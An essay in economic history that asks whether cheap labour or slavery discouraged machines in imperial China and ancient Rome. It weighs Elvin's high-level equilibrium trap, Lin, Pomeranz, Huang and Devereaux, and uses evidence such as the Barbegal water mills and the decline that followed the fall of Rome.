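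Growth of this kind can happen without powered machinery. Hartwell (1966), in *Markets, Technology, and the Structure of Enterprise*, compared the changes in China between about 750 and 1100 with those in Europe from the Crusades to the eve of the French Revolution. The changes he compared were the spread of money, new forms of credit, more trade between regions and the settlement of marginal land. Europe had all of these for centuries before Britain industrialised.

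People who doubt that China was close to industrialising point out that it lacked steam power, machine tools and experimental science. The three were connected in Britain. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 used the weight of the atmosphere to push a piston into a partial vacuum, and Europeans had learned about atmospheric pressure and vacuums from experiments in the previous century. James Watt's more efficient engine needed an accurately bored cylinder, which ironmasters could make only with a new machine tool. Song engineers had pistons, cranks and good cast iron, but there is no sign that they were working towards a steam engine.

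The lack of steam would not have stopped China from starting to mechanise, since Arkwright's early mills ran on water. It would have mattered more as industry grew, because good river sites are limited and, if Wagner is right about sulphur, coal-smelted iron needed a stronger blast. China might also have developed engines by 1500, even though it had none in 1100. But Europe took about six centuries to get from its first blast furnaces to Darby's use of coke. If the Song economy was on a similar path, it probably needed several more centuries of growth. There is good evidence that the Song had a long boom, but only poor evidence that it was close to an industrial revolution.

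### Why the growth ended

Conquest is the most obvious explanation. By Wagner's figures, two neighbouring northern prefectures, Cizhou and Xingzhou, supplied more than 75 per cent of the quota iron in 1078. The Song lost both to the Jurchen, along with their capital, Kaifeng, and the city's customers for iron and coal. Conquest can make an industry collapse whatever its workers earn.

However, ironmaking continued under the new rulers. Archaeologists have found more than 50 Jin-period smelting sites around a large mine in Heilongjiang, in the far north-east, with housing for about 1,000 workers. The furnaces there were only two to three metres high, which surprised Wagner, because small furnaces suit isolated villages better than a major ironmaking region. The Jurchen may have acquired only part of the Song technology. But near Anyang, in the old Song heartland, archaeologists believe one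 ironworks with much larger furnaces operated from the Song into the Ming dynasty, which began in 1368. Wagner also sees no reason to think the Chinese ever forgot how to make coke. Wang Zhen described his thread machine as common in the north after both the Jurchen and the Mongols had conquered the region.

Rodriguez dates the end of the growth to the middle of the thirteenth century, more than a hundred years after the Song lost the north to the Jurchen. If that is right, the Jurchen conquest cannot have ended growth in China as a whole, though it may have ended the northern iron boom. The Mongol conquest fits the later date better. Neither invasion explains why similar growth did not resume in the long periods of peace that followed.

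The shift of people and government to the south might have had a more lasting effect. Southern ironmakers had plenty of forest and expanded by using charcoal, according to Wagner, so they had less reason than northerners to solve the problems of coal. Southern farmers mostly grew rice, and *Rice, Technology, and History* describes how they raised yields over the centuries by putting more skilled labour into their land. Both could have steered the economy away from coal and machinery, but the south also had fast streams for water wheels and good waterways for trade, so the move need not have slowed growth.

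Government policy had mixed effects. Under the Song, regulated ironworks paid a tenth of their output in tax and, on Hartwell's reading, had to sell the rest to officials at a fixed price. That probably discouraged some investment, but the rule was in force during the boom. The state was also a major buyer of iron, which it used for weapons and coins. Zurndorfer describes how the Mongols promoted cotton by setting up offices to advise farmers, giving it favourable tax rates in 1296, and buying large quantities of cloth for army uniforms. These policies can help explain why particular industries rose or fell, but they do not show that the state was generally hostile to industry.

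### What cheap labour can explain

Low wages are a poor explanation for the end of Song growth, because land was still available. The government was opening up large areas south of the Yangzi, and settlers were farming land that earlier generations had not farmed. As in Rothbarth's account of America, employers would have had to match what a labourer could earn on a new plot, so wages should not have fallen very low. If Jones is right that farm output was growing faster than the population, food per person was also rising, and a general fall in living standards is unlikely. This is an inference from land and harvests, and a good series of real wages would be a better test.

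The adoption of Wang Zhen's machine is consistent with this. In the hemp-cloth districts, twisting by hand evidently cost more than using the machine, at least when several households shared one.

Song producers also responded to prices as Hicks would have expected, but they economised on wood. When firewood and charcoal became scarce in the north, ironmakers turned to coal, even though it needed a stronger blast. This saved forests, but not necessarily labour. In Su Shi's poem about the coal-fired ironworks, "Ten thousand men exert themselves, a thousand supervise."

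Cheap labour could still have affected particular tasks. Ships with treadmills needed large crews, and a family with nothing else to do in winter had little reason to pay for a machine to join ramie fibres, even if someone had designed one. Cheap labour may also have reduced the reward for inventing a machine to draw out cotton. But if it kept machines out of China more generally, it probably did so later, once the population had filled the new land.

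## Ming and Qing China: the high-level equilibrium trap and its critics

Chinese farmers kept clearing new land under the Ming (1368–1644) and Qing (1644–1911) dynasties, and the cultivated area roughly doubled between the late fourteenth century and the nineteenth. Over the same period, the population rose from about 60 million to more than 400 million, and cultivated land per person fell from 8.7 mu to 2.7 (a mu is about a sixth of an acre). Lin (1995), in *The Needham Puzzle*, takes these figures from the economic historian Kang Chao. They are rough, partly because Chao sometimes had to pair a count of land with a count of people from another decade.

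The title of Lin's article refers to Joseph Needham, who wrote a huge history of Chinese science. Needham asked why China had once been so far ahead of other civilisations, and why it no longer was. The historian Mark Elvin gave the best-known economic explanation of why China lost its lead, in an essay of 1972 and then in *The Pattern of the Chinese Past* (1973). He argued that late imperial China was in a high-level equilibrium trap: its economy was so productive by old methods, and so short of land and resources per person, that new machines were not profitable. Elvin listed advances in technology, including new fertilisers and food plants, hothouses, and cellars for spinning cotton. But he thought these only kept pace with population growth, so income per person stayed about the same.

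### A ceiling on what the land could feed

Elvin's argument about farming rests on a diagram, which Daniel Little explains curve by curve in *The High-level Equilibrium Trap* (1998). It plots output against labour for a fixed area of land. Each curve shows the harvest under one "practice", a particular mix of seed, fertiliser, tools and organisation. The curves flatten because each additional worker adds less than the one before. A straight line shows how much food the workers need to survive, so the gap between a curve and the line is the surplus.

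Population grows until the harvest curve meets the subsistence line. Farmers can then adopt a better practice, which raises the curve and makes room for more people. Eventually they reach a ceiling, the largest harvests that traditional methods can produce. The trap is the point where this ceiling meets the subsistence line. There, the land feeds as many people as it can without modern science, but leaves no surplus.

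For example, suppose a district using the best traditional methods produces 20 × √L rations a year, where L is the number of workers and one ration keeps one worker alive for a year.

| Workers | Harvest (rations) | Surplus after everyone has eaten | Added by one more worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 225 | 300 | 75 | 0.67 |
| 400 | 400 | 0 | 0.50 |

If the district had started with poorer methods that produced only 16 × √L rations, its population would have stopped growing at 256 workers. Learning the best methods would then have raised the harvest to 320 rations, creating a surplus of 64 that would have disappeared once the population reached 400 workers.

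Little argues that the diagram cannot explain why technology stopped improving, because it assumes a fixed set of techniques. A better plough or a cheap pump would raise the ceiling, and someone could invent one as easily when there are 400 workers as when there are 100. The diagram describes a trap only if something about the crowded district makes invention less likely. The lack of a surplus could do this, since nobody can pay for experiments or new equipment when people eat the whole harvest.

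However, China did have a surplus. Chao pointed out that a population could reach Elvin's trap only if people shared food almost equally. In the example, an employer who pays each worker one ration would stop hiring at 100 workers, because the next one would add less than a ration. The population could reach 400 only if the owners of the other 100 rations gave them away. Little cites Victor Lippit's estimate that about 30 per cent of rural China's output was potentially available as surplus, much of which went to landlords, moneylenders and the state.

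Lin cites a similar figure for 1933, when 31 per cent of China's net output was left after essential consumption. In the 1950s, the Communist government invested 24 per cent of national income while farming methods were still largely traditional. These figures are from much later than the period in question, but by then China had even less land per person than in most of the Ming and Qing. A lack of money to invest is therefore a poor explanation for why China did not mechanise.

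### Cheap labour, expensive materials and efficient markets

Elvin's other arguments could be right even if there was a surplus. One is that population growth made labour cheap while materials and capital became more expensive. That combination can make a machine not worth buying, and it gave peasants and merchants good reason to concentrate on "economizing on resources and fixed capital", as Elvin put it (quoted in Vries 2013, *Escaping poverty*).

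Elvin also argued that markets reduced the need for machines. When cloth or grain ran short in one region, merchants could quickly bring more from elsewhere by boat, which he called "a faster and surer remedy than the contrivance of machines". Merchants bought yarn and cloth in the market from vast numbers of households and had no part in making it. They had the money to pay for inventions but knew little about spinning, and the spinners who understood the work had no money. Merchants could also earn more by buying from more households.

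Elvin also thought that, because the Chinese economy was so large, it would have taken a much larger rise in demand to disturb it than in eighteenth-century Britain. This argument is less convincing, because an inventor in a large market can spread the cost of invention over more buyers.

According to Elvin, Chinese water transport was so good that in the early twentieth century boats still carried most goods more cheaply than railways over comparable routes. But Little doubts that this should count as a trap, since there is no reason to replace a boat with a more expensive train. It would be a trap only if the new method would get much cheaper with use and nobody could afford the losses until then. A firm might know that a machine will be cheaper than hand work in five years and still go bankrupt in the second year.

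### Spinning at home for almost nothing

Kang Chao's version of the argument starts from the peasant household, where the opportunity cost of labour can be close to zero. A family feeds its grandmother and daughters whether they spin or not, so it can sell yarn at a price at which an employer who has to pay hired spinners enough to live on would lose money.

Suppose a person needs nine coins a day to live and can spin one skein a day by hand. A family might accept two coins a skein for the work. A workshop buys a machine on which one worker can spin four skeins a day. Wages alone come to nine coins a day, or 2.25 coins a skein, so the family undercuts the workshop even though the workshop's spinner is four times as productive. With a machine that makes twelve skeins a day, wages would fall to 0.75 coins a skein, and the workshop could undercut the family if the machine cost less than 1.25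 coins a skein. Cheap family labour can therefore keep out a modest early machine but not a very good one. However, nobody may develop the very good machine, because the early ones lose money.

The historian Philip Huang describes a similar process, which he calls involution, in which families work more and more and total output rises, but each day of work brings in less. In *Revisiting "the Great Divergence"*, Huang (2023) cites Xu Xinwu's estimates that growing one mu of cotton and then spinning and weaving it took 160 to 180 days, compared with 10 days for a mu of rice and 7 for winter wheat. The cotton mu produced three to four times as much value as the rice mu, so a day spent on cotton and cloth earned roughly a fifth as much as a day spent on rice. The gap was smaller for silk. Growing mulberries, raising silkworms and reeling the thread took nine times as much labour as rice, also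 for three to four times the value.

Families accepted these returns because they had so little land. In Songjiang, the cotton district around present-day Shanghai, a typical farm had only one or two acres, and growing cotton let the family earn much more from them. Farms that hired workers could not accept the same returns, because they had to pay a full wage for each day's work. According to Huang, such farms were fairly common until the change from Ming to Qing, but then lost out to family farms as cotton land rose to three or four times the price of rice land.

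This is good evidence that family labour could drive out employers, but only indirect evidence about machines, because Huang's hired-labour farms used much the same tools as their neighbours. Still, a workshop owner with a slightly better spinning machine would have faced the same competition.

### Was labour really so plentiful?

Lin's main objection is that the timing is wrong. By Chao's figures, China had 5.5 mu of farmland per person around 1100 and 8.7 mu by the 1390s, after its population had fallen. If cheap labour had been discouraging invention, labour-saving tools should have become more common in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries. But the steady flow of new farm tools ended after the twelfth century and did not resume, even in the middle of the seventeenth century, when the population fell again and land per person rose to almost 8 mu.

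The history of spinning also fits Lin's objection. In *Defining the Explicanda in the 'West and the Rest' Debate*, Elvin (2008) writes that the Chinese had abandoned their water-powered spinning machines by the first half of the Ming. Land was still fairly plentiful then, so the switch from hemp to cotton is a better explanation than cheap labour.

Elvin adds that people in the Qing period still twisted thread on simpler machines, in which one belt turned many spindles. These machines were evidently profitable despite low wages. Elvin himself asks why they never inspired anyone to build a machine that could spin cotton.

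A fall in population does not necessarily encourage invention, because it also leaves inventors with fewer customers. The wars that killed people in China disrupted trade too. But Lin is right that peace returned after 1368 and the new tools still did not appear.

Lin also denies that farm labour was idle for most of the year. Farmers who grew two crops had to harvest the first and plant the second at the same time, and often ran short of workers. In the 1920s, John Lossing Buck found that Chinese farmers averaged only about a month and a half a year without field work, mostly in the northern winter. The irrigated south had hardly any slack season. This suggests a demand for tools that would speed up the harvest, though a machine that works for three weeks a year has to save a lot of labour in that time to be worth its price. It is weaker evidence of a labour shortage in spinning, because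 women, children and old people could spin while the men were in the fields.

Irrigation pumps provide the best direct test of whether cheap labour held back machines. Between about 1860 and 1937, Chinese engineers in Shanghai learned to make almost every kind of modern machinery, including kerosene-powered pumps that could replace people on treadmills. Manufacturers offered free training to anyone who would operate their machines. Yet Elvin found that farmers bought the pumps only where they had to raise water in two stages, where labour was unusually expensive, as around Wuxi, or where farms were much larger than the usual peasant holding, as in parts of the northern Jiangsu coast.

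Low wages can explain much of this pattern, but small farms also mattered. A family with one acre would use a pump for only a few hours at a time, and would have to pay the whole price itself unless it shared the pump with neighbours. A lack of knowledge cannot explain the pattern, because the pumps were on sale and the makers would teach people to use them. Elvin concluded that the difficulty in most places was "finding a way to make 'progress' pay", though he admitted that nobody had worked out exactly which conditions made the old economy so resistant.

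### Lin's answer to Needham

Lin thinks that the supply of inventions failed, rather than the demand for them. In his model, farmers and artisans try out small changes as they work, and each attempt is like a random draw from all possible techniques. The technique drawn counts as an invention only if it is better than the existing method. If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. If p is one in a million, the chance of at least one invention in a year is 63 per cent with a million attempts and 86 per cent with two million.

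China had about twice as many people as Europe until around 1300, so it should have produced more inventions. But as techniques get better, they become harder to improve. If the chance that an attempt succeeds falls to one in ten million, two million attempts a year have only an 18 per cent chance of producing an improvement. Lin argues that China reached this stage after the twelfth century, and that Europe escaped it in the seventeenth by turning to deliberate experiment and science. One experimenter can make thousands of attempts in a year, and scientific knowledge makes each of them more likely to succeed.

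Needham blamed China's failure to make the same change on a bureaucratic state in which merchants had low standing, while Wen-yuan Qian blamed a unified empire that could suppress new ideas. Lin thinks both exaggerate. From 1451, rich men could buy offices and even academic degrees, and followers of the unorthodox philosopher Wang Yangming kept spreading his teaching after the court had banned it three times. Lin instead blames the civil service examinations. Government office was by far the most rewarding career, so talented people studied for the exams and had little reason to learn mathematics or experimental methods.

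Lin's theory explains why growth continued in Europe better than it explains why China lacked a spinning machine. Lin concedes that historians disagree about how much science contributed to eighteenth-century inventions. Building a spinning jenny took patience and good carpentry, but no physics that a Ming craftsman lacked. By the middle of the nineteenth century science was clearly important, and Elvin now agrees that it turned what might have been a brief European boom into lasting growth. Lin also claims that there is always a demand for more cost-effective technology. This is true by definition, but it does not show that there is always a demand for labour-saving machines, which may not be cost-effective when wages are low.

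### How poor was the Yangzi delta?

In *The Great Divergence* (2000), the historian Kenneth Pomeranz argued that as late as 1800 people in the Yangzi delta, the region around Shanghai and Suzhou, lived about as well as people in England. The delta was the most crowded and commercial part of China, so if Elvin was right about the trap, it should have been close to subsistence. Pomeranz argued that it was not. Both England and the delta had busy markets and a great deal of handicraft industry, and both were running short of land for food, fuel and fibre.

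In Pomeranz's account, England was also heading towards using ever more labour to save land. It escaped because coal replaced wood, and because slaves and settlers in the Americas supplied sugar, cotton and timber that would otherwise have needed huge areas of English land. The Yangzi delta had no equivalent. Pomeranz gives land shortage as much importance as Elvin did, but treats it as a problem that England shared.

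Pomeranz has since moved the divergence to an earlier date. According to Huang, he did so largely because Li Bozhong and Jan Luiten van Zanden found in 2012 that output per person around 1820 was about twice as high in Holland as in Songjiang. In the preface to a new edition, Pomeranz provisionally accepts the output estimates that Stephen Broadberry, Hanhui Guan and David Daokui Li published in 2018. These put China's output per person in 1700 at roughly the European average. Studies of this kind usually place the Yangzi delta 50 to 75 per cent above the Chinese average, which would have made it about as rich as the Netherlands in 1700 and slightly richer than Britain. It fell behind both during the eighteenth century.

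Most of that change came from decline in China. Pomeranz notes that Dutch output per person in 1800–1807 was only 5 per cent above its peaks in the 1590s and 1640s, while rapid population growth was pushing incomes down across China. A graph in Merchants and Mechanics' *The Great Divergence* (2018) shows a similar pattern beginning earlier, with little trend in either region until about 1650, then growth in the leading part of Europe and a steep fall in the delta. Broadberry puts more emphasis on Europe's past. In his view, Britain and Holland had differed from other economies since the fourteenth century because they kept their gains after each burst of growth, while the others lost theirs.

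The fall in Chinese incomes supports Elvin's claim that population growth was using up the surplus, but the fall came late. If the delta was as rich as the Netherlands in 1700, it was not in a subsistence trap then, and it had already gone several centuries without developing a cotton-spinning machine. The income estimates are less certain for China than for Europe because far fewer records survive.

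The gap looks larger when measured by wages. Robert Allen and four colleagues (2011), in *Wages, Prices and Living Standards in China*, found that building workers in eighteenth-century Chinese cities could afford about as much as those in the poorer parts of Europe, but far less than those in London or Amsterdam. Horesh (2023), in *Still Room for Debate on China and the Great Divergence*, points out that much of the argument about the date of the divergence has depended on real wages. Pomeranz doubts that they are a good guide. Few Chinese lived mainly from wages. Vries reports that only about 5 per cent of Japan's working population did so in 1879, and that the share in China was probably similar. A builder's pay in Suzhou is therefore weak evidence of the value of a village grandmother's time. Real wages also don't measure the cost of labour relative to the cost of a machine and its fuel.

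Pomeranz and Huang still disagree about farming. Pomeranz cites estimates that farm workers in the delta produced almost as much as English ones around 1820, with a gap of less than 10 per cent. Huang replies that Li reached such figures by counting women's spinning and weaving as industry, although the same family did both kinds of work on the same farm. Both could be right about the numbers, in which case men's field work in the delta was fairly productive and the very cheap labour came from the women and children who made yarn and cloth. That would fit Chao's theory better than the idea of a general surplus of labour.

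### Landlords, tenants and shrinking farms

Brenner and Isett (2002), in *England's Divergence from China's Yangzi Delta*, reject Pomeranz's comparison and attribute cheap labour to how people held land. During the seventeenth century, many peasants in the delta gained secure tenancies at fixed rents. Landlords could not evict them as long as they paid, or raise the rent when land became scarce. Because these families did not have to compete to keep their land, they could divide it among their sons and help them marry young. Between 1400 and 1800, the population of the delta's core tripled, and the average holding shrank from 2.9 acres to 1 acre.

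English tenant farmers had to bid for their leases. A neighbour with a larger, more efficient farm would have outbid a farmer who split the land among several sons, so holdings grew and many people came to work for wages. Huang puts the typical English farm in the eighteenth century at 100 to 150 acres.

The landlords of the delta had money, since they took 40 to 50 per cent of the main summer crop, but a better harvest did not bring them more rent, so they had no reason to pay for improvements. They bought land, lent money, traded, and educated their sons for the civil service examinations. This helps to explain why a country with a large surplus invested so little of it in production. Tenants had a good incentive to improve their methods, because a tenant who pays a fixed rent keeps the whole gain, but on an acre of land they could afford only cheap improvements, such as better seed or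 more fertiliser.

The weakest part of Brenner and Isett's case is the claim that security protected peasants from competition. Huang found evidence that cotton-growing families competed fiercely for land and drove out the larger farms. Couples also did not simply have as many children as they could. Brenner and Isett use an estimate of at least 7.4 births per woman, but Elvin and two colleagues later calculated that married women in the lower Yangzi region had only a little over five children, although they typically married at about 17. Elvin thinks couples must have been limiting births. Even so, dividing land among sons would have made farms smaller, and small farms made labour cheap and machines hard to afford.

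### Cause or result?

Low wages might have resulted from the lack of machines. Workers earn little when they produce little, and in the long run mechanisation raised wages wherever it spread. Vries doubts that low wages were an important cause of the lack of machines. Until foreign goods arrived in large quantities, Chinese producers competed mostly with one another, and all of them paid Chinese wages. Anyone who found a cheaper method could have undercut the rest, just as in Britain.

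This does not quite answer Elvin, because some machines would have been profitable at British wages but not at Chinese ones, whatever wages rival producers paid. But Vries also names industries, including copper mining, coal mining and irrigation, in which he thinks innovations would have been profitable even at Chinese wages. If he is right, low wages cannot explain why those industries lacked them. He adds that the Dutch Republic had high wages, cheap credit and access to coal but did not industrialise early.

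Cheap labour and a lack of new machines can also reinforce each other. Without new machines, output per worker stagnated. As the population grew, the value of an extra worker's time fell, which made new machines less attractive. This process probably did not start the slowdown in Chinese invention, which began when land was relatively plentiful. But it could have prolonged the slowdown, especially from the eighteenth century, when incomes were falling and millions of women were spinning cotton for very little pay.

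Cheap labour did not keep machines out of China once very good ones existed elsewhere. In the second half of the nineteenth century, machine-made British yarn began to undercut Chinese hand spinners. In the early twentieth century, cotton mills spread quickly in Chinese cities, partly because wages there were low. Survivors of a collapse who had a design for a good spinning machine would be more like the owners of these mills than like a Ming inventor with a clumsy prototype, if they could get the parts and the power.

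Even then, labour that was cheap at home was not always cheap for a factory. In *From home production to modern mills*, Yu and van Nederveen Meerkerk (2025) studied five cities that had about 85 per cent of China's spinning-mill workers. In the 1920s and 1930s, women outnumbered men by three or four to one in the mills of Shanghai, Wuxi and Wuhan, but made up only about an eighth of the workers in Tianjin and Qingdao. Earlier historians had explained the difference mainly by customs that kept northern women at home. Jack Goldstone went further, arguing that such customs, backed by the state, kept women out of factories across most of China.

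Yu and van Nederveen Meerkerk find that fewer women went to the mills from districts where families still made cotton textiles at home, though they do not deny that custom also mattered. In some places factory yarn had wiped out hand spinning, so women had less to lose by taking a mill job. In others, families kept spinning, or bought factory yarn and wove it into cloth. To hire a woman who could weave at home, a mill had to offer enough to make up for the lost weaving and her absence from the household. The northern mills hired men instead and kept running.

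## Rome: slavery, water mills and the techniques lost after the empire

Roman employers could buy workers as well as hire them, and for much of the twentieth century many historians thought this was why the Romans used machines so little. The historian Moses Finley is most closely associated with this claim. In a 1965 article, quoted in *Innovation and Economic Progress in the Ancient World* (2015), he cited the notebooks of Alexis de Tocqueville, who toured the United States in 1831. A merchant in Louisville had told Tocqueville that slavery "deprives us of the energy and spirit of enterprise" found in the free states. Finley added that Greek and Roman slavery had operated in a different context. In *The Ancient Economy* (1973), he went further, arguing that people have not always treated technical progress, productivity or even efficiency as important goals. Ito (2011) calls Finley's opinion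 on slavery the cornerstone of his view of ancient economic history.

The claim that slavery held back machines in Rome combines an argument about prices with one about attitudes. The price argument is that an owner who already has slaves may save little by buying a machine, although slaves can cost more than a machine when captives are scarce. The argument about attitudes is that landowners who despised manual work would not have spent their time improving it.

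The evidence for contempt of profit and mechanics comes mostly from rich authors. The historian Bret Devereaux (2022), in *Collections*, writes that their disdain for profit now looks like a pose, since archaeologists have found a large trade in basic goods and historians have found that Roman finance was more sophisticated than Finley thought. An essay from the Stanford Humanities Center raises the question of what a farmer in fourth-century Corinth would have thought of the supposed contempt for mechanics. It also cites Serafina Cuomo's point that craftsmen made many of their innovations in scattered places and seldom wrote them down. The lack of such innovations in ancient books is therefore weak evidence that workshops never changed their methods.

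### Vespasian and the columns

The best-known story about Roman labour and machines comes from Suetonius's *The Life of Vespasian*, written around AD 120, some forty years after the emperor's death. An engineer promised to move some heavy columns to the Capitol at small expense. Vespasian rewarded him well but declined to use the invention, saying, "You must let me feed my poor commons." Wilson (2002), in *Machines, Power and the Ancient Economy*, takes this to mean feeding them by giving them paid work.

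Even if the story is true, it is a poor example of cheap labour keeping out a machine. The engineer's method was cheaper than hiring people, and Vespasian turned it down because he wanted to pay the wages. The people he wanted to employ were the free poor of Rome, so the story is not about slavery either. He could refuse the method because he was an emperor paying for public works, whereas a baker who turned down a cheaper way to grind flour might lose customers to a rival who used it.

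Suetonius put the story in a list of Vespasian's generous acts, among gifts to poets, teachers and impoverished senators. It shows that a Roman author thought an emperor could earn praise by keeping people in work rather than saving money, but it is not evidence that emperors usually did so or that private owners ever did.

### Water mills in a slave society

In 1984 Örjan Wikander overturned the view, held by Finley's generation, that the Romans knew about the water mill but seldom built one, and that it became common only in the Middle Ages. Wilson explains in *The uptake of mechanical technology in the ancient world* that the kinds of writing that survive had misled historians. Poets and philosophers rarely mentioned mills. References multiply in the fourth and fifth centuries because legal codes, saints' lives and, later, monastic charters deal with ordinary property.

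The number of excavated mills peaks clearly in the second and third centuries, a period from which no surviving literary work mentions mills. In the 22 years after Wikander's study, the number of known sites tripled and the peak became more pronounced. Wilson considered whether Roman mills are easier to find because the Romans built in stone. He thinks not, since many Roman mills in northern Europe were wooden, and Roman mills have had longer to wash away than later ones.

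Kevin Greene reconsidered Finley's case in *Technological innovation and economic progress in the ancient world* (2000). *The second century CE Roman watermills of Barbegal* (Sürmelihindi, Leveau and colleagues, 2018) cites this as one of several works showing considerable Roman innovation, especially in hydraulics.

Barbegal, near Arles in southern France, had sixteen water wheels in two rows of eight down a hillside. Around AD 120 to 130, engineers diverted one of Arles's aqueducts to the site and built a new branch to supply the city. Water fell onto the top of each wheel, collected in a basin below it, and ran through a wooden channel to the next. Passchier, Bourgeois and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing the hydraulics of the world's first industrial complex*, put the drop at each wheel at about 2.5 metres and the flow down each row at less than 0.13 cubic metres a second.

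These figures give an upper limit on the power of the mills:

power per wheel = density of water × gravity × flow × drop = 1,000 × 9.81 × 0.13 × 2.5 ≈ 3,200 watts

Sixteen wheels could therefore have produced at most about 51 kilowatts, roughly the power of a small car's engine. If half of that was lost before reaching the millstones, and a person can work steadily at about 75 watts, the complex did the work of up to 340 people.

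Sürmelihindi and colleagues repeat an estimate that the Barbegal mills could grind 25 tonnes of flour a day, enough for at least 27,000 people. That may be too high, because each wheel would have had to grind 65 kilograms an hour around the clock. Wilson cites 20 kilograms an hour for a mill of similar type on the Danish island of Fyn. At that rate, the Barbegal mills would have made less than 8 tonnes a day.

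The wheels at Barbegal have rotted away, but the water was rich in dissolved limestone and left a hard crust on the wood. Sürmelihindi and colleagues studied 142 pieces of this crust. Its oxygen isotopes vary with the temperature of the water, so the layers record the seasons. The record repeatedly breaks off in late summer or autumn and resumes in winter, which means the mills stood idle for several months in most years. A city needs flour all year, and flour does not keep well, so the researchers suggest that the mills supplied bakers of ship's biscuit at the nearby ports, where sailings stopped in late autumn. They infer this from the timing and the location. But if the mills stood idle for months, their owners must have expected to save a great deal of labour in the rest of the year.

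Historians once cited the Barbegal water mills as evidence that slavery held back machines. The first excavator dated the mills to the end of the third century, and historians argued that the spread of Christianity and the end of slavery had freed engineers to use natural power. Excavations in the early 1990s redated the mills to the second century, when slavery was still widespread. According to Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *Layers of carbonate provide insight into the world of the ancient Romans*, they ran for about a hundred years.

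Slavery therefore did not prevent Romans from mechanising one of their most common and tedious tasks, though it may have slowed them down. Wilson's counts show that mills were more numerous than historians had thought, but not what share of Roman flour came from them, and Devereaux thinks the change from muscle to water was only beginning. There is also little evidence of what a mill cost. The emperor Diocletian's price edict of 301 capped the price of a hand mill's stones at 250 denarii, a donkey mill's at 1,250, a horse mill's at 1,500 and a water mill's at 2,000. Wilson points out that these prices leave out the building and the channel, which were probably the expensive parts.

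### Saws and mines

Water also drove saws. Regular marks on the Barbegal crusts show that a mechanical saw had cut the planks, the earliest known use of one on wood according to Passchier and colleagues. Late Roman workshops in Jordan and Turkey cut stone with water-driven saws.

Roman miners released water to wash away soil and rock, which saved a great deal of digging. Wilson argues that when they stopped doing this in the third century, the supply of gold and other metals fell, which may have harmed the whole economy. About 1,000 stone mortars of nearly identical proportions at the Três Minas gold mine in Portugal show that miners there also used crushing machines. Wilson thought water drove these machines, but Wahl-Clerici (2013) finds no proof of this and considers muscle much more likely.

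Mines are also a poor test of whether machines were worth their cost. In *Mining, Capitalism, and Roman Economies*, Gosner quotes David Mattingly and John Salmon's view that Roman mines were imperial enterprises in which "cost was no part of the calculation". If so, an emperor might have installed a machine that no private owner would have bought, or kept thousands of labourers where a machine would have been cheaper.

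### Why Rome had no use for a steam engine

Romans of the first century knew that steam could turn an object. Heron of Alexandria described the aeolipile, a hollow ball that spun as steam escaped from it. Devereaux explains that it was useless as an engine because it burned a lot of fuel for very little power and someone had to keep refilling it with cold water.

A better design would still have needed a job it could do more cheaply than people or animals. Newcomen's engine of 1712 also wasted most of its fuel, but it pumped water out of coal mines, where fuel cost almost nothing. At a gold or iron mine, carting in the coal would have made it more expensive than, in Devereaux's words, "a whole bunch of burly fellows". Britain had deep coal mines because it had few trees. By 1000, forest covered only about 15 per cent of England, and from the sixteenth century households increasingly burned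 coal. Miners exhausted the seams near the surface, dug deeper, and by the late seventeenth century needed better pumps.

The Romans burned some coal but relied mainly on wood and charcoal. Their deep mines were mostly for precious metals, so they had no flooded mines with cheap fuel at the surface. They would also have struggled to build a steam engine. Europeans had spent three centuries learning to make strong metal cylinders for cannon before Newcomen needed one for his engine, and Devereaux thinks the Romans would have had to develop new techniques or cast every part in bronze.

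Britain's textile industry later gave engines a second use, because spinning needs a lot of turning motion. Roman women spun with a drop spindle, a weighted stick that twists the thread as it hangs, and did not have the spinning wheel. Devereaux argues that the wheel would not have helped much, since Roman looms were too slow to use all the extra thread. This is the weakest step in his argument. By his own figure, spinning took at least 80 per cent of the work of turning fibre into cloth. If 100 hours of work included 80 of spinning and 20 of weaving, a device that halved the spinning time would have cut the total to 60 hours, even with the old loom. The Romans had enough spinning to make machinery useful, but their lack of that machinery was a real obstacle to using engines.

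Devereaux admits that he cannot rule out other routes to industrialisation, but The Roots of Progress' *Why no Roman Industrial Revolution?* objects that he gives them no weight. One such route might have started with water power, which the Romans had and which drove Wang Zhen's thread machine and Arkwright's early mills. Devereaux's case is much stronger for the steam engine. Higher wages in Rome would have made an engine more attractive, but fuel would still have been expensive and the cylinder hard to make.

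Devereaux attributes Roman prosperity to peace, a common currency and trade across the Mediterranean, which allowed farmers to specialise and good presses and mills to spread from one province to another. Some estimates put the gain in production at about 25 per cent, though he calls them very speculative. Much of the growth disappeared with the institutions it depended on.

### What disappeared after the fifth century

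In *The Fall of Rome* (2005), the historian and archaeologist Bryan Ward-Perkins measures the decline by what ordinary people owned. Under the empire, a peasant in northern Italy might eat from dishes made near Naples, store wine or oil in a North African jar and sleep under a tiled roof. Kilns at La Graufesenque in southern France fired 30,000 pots at a time, according to Times Higher Education's *The end of the world as they knew it*. The losses after the fifth century varied by region and were worst in Britain.

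| Measure | After the empire | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel-made pottery in Britain | Disappeared in the early fifth century | Almost 300 years |
| Trade, coinage and towns in southern Britain | Fell below the level before the Roman conquest of AD 43 | Back to that earlier level by about 700 |
| Roof tiles on ordinary buildings | Far fewer and of worse quality | Several centuries |
| Quality, quantity and reach of pottery across the West | Fell almost everywhere | Perhaps the fourteenth century, some 800 years |

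The figure for tiles comes from *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilisation 3* (2006), a reader's summary of the book. According to the summary, even modest farm sheds once had tiled roofs.

Ward-Perkins found a smaller decline around the Mediterranean. Potters in North Africa went on exporting tableware until the late seventh century, but to fewer and richer customers. Potters in northern Italy still used the wheel, but by then they made little except a simple round cooking pot, whereas earlier potters there had made jugs, plates, casseroles and mixing bowls.

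Pots and tiles are imperfect measures of living standards. They do not show how well people ate, and they survive in the ground while wooden bowls and thatch rot, so a switch to wood and thatch can look like poverty. But such a switch cannot explain why the pots that Britons still made were crumbly and impractical.

### Why Britain gave up the potter's wheel

Britons stopped using the potter's wheel after Roman rule ended, although it is cheap, needs no fuel and saves labour. Ward-Perkins considers whether they dropped it for cultural reasons, as they may have done with mortared stone and brick, which people associated with Roman display. He rejects this because nobody's identity depended on how they shaped a cooking pot. He concludes that there were presumably too few customers left to support a specialist potter, though he admits this is "hard to credit".

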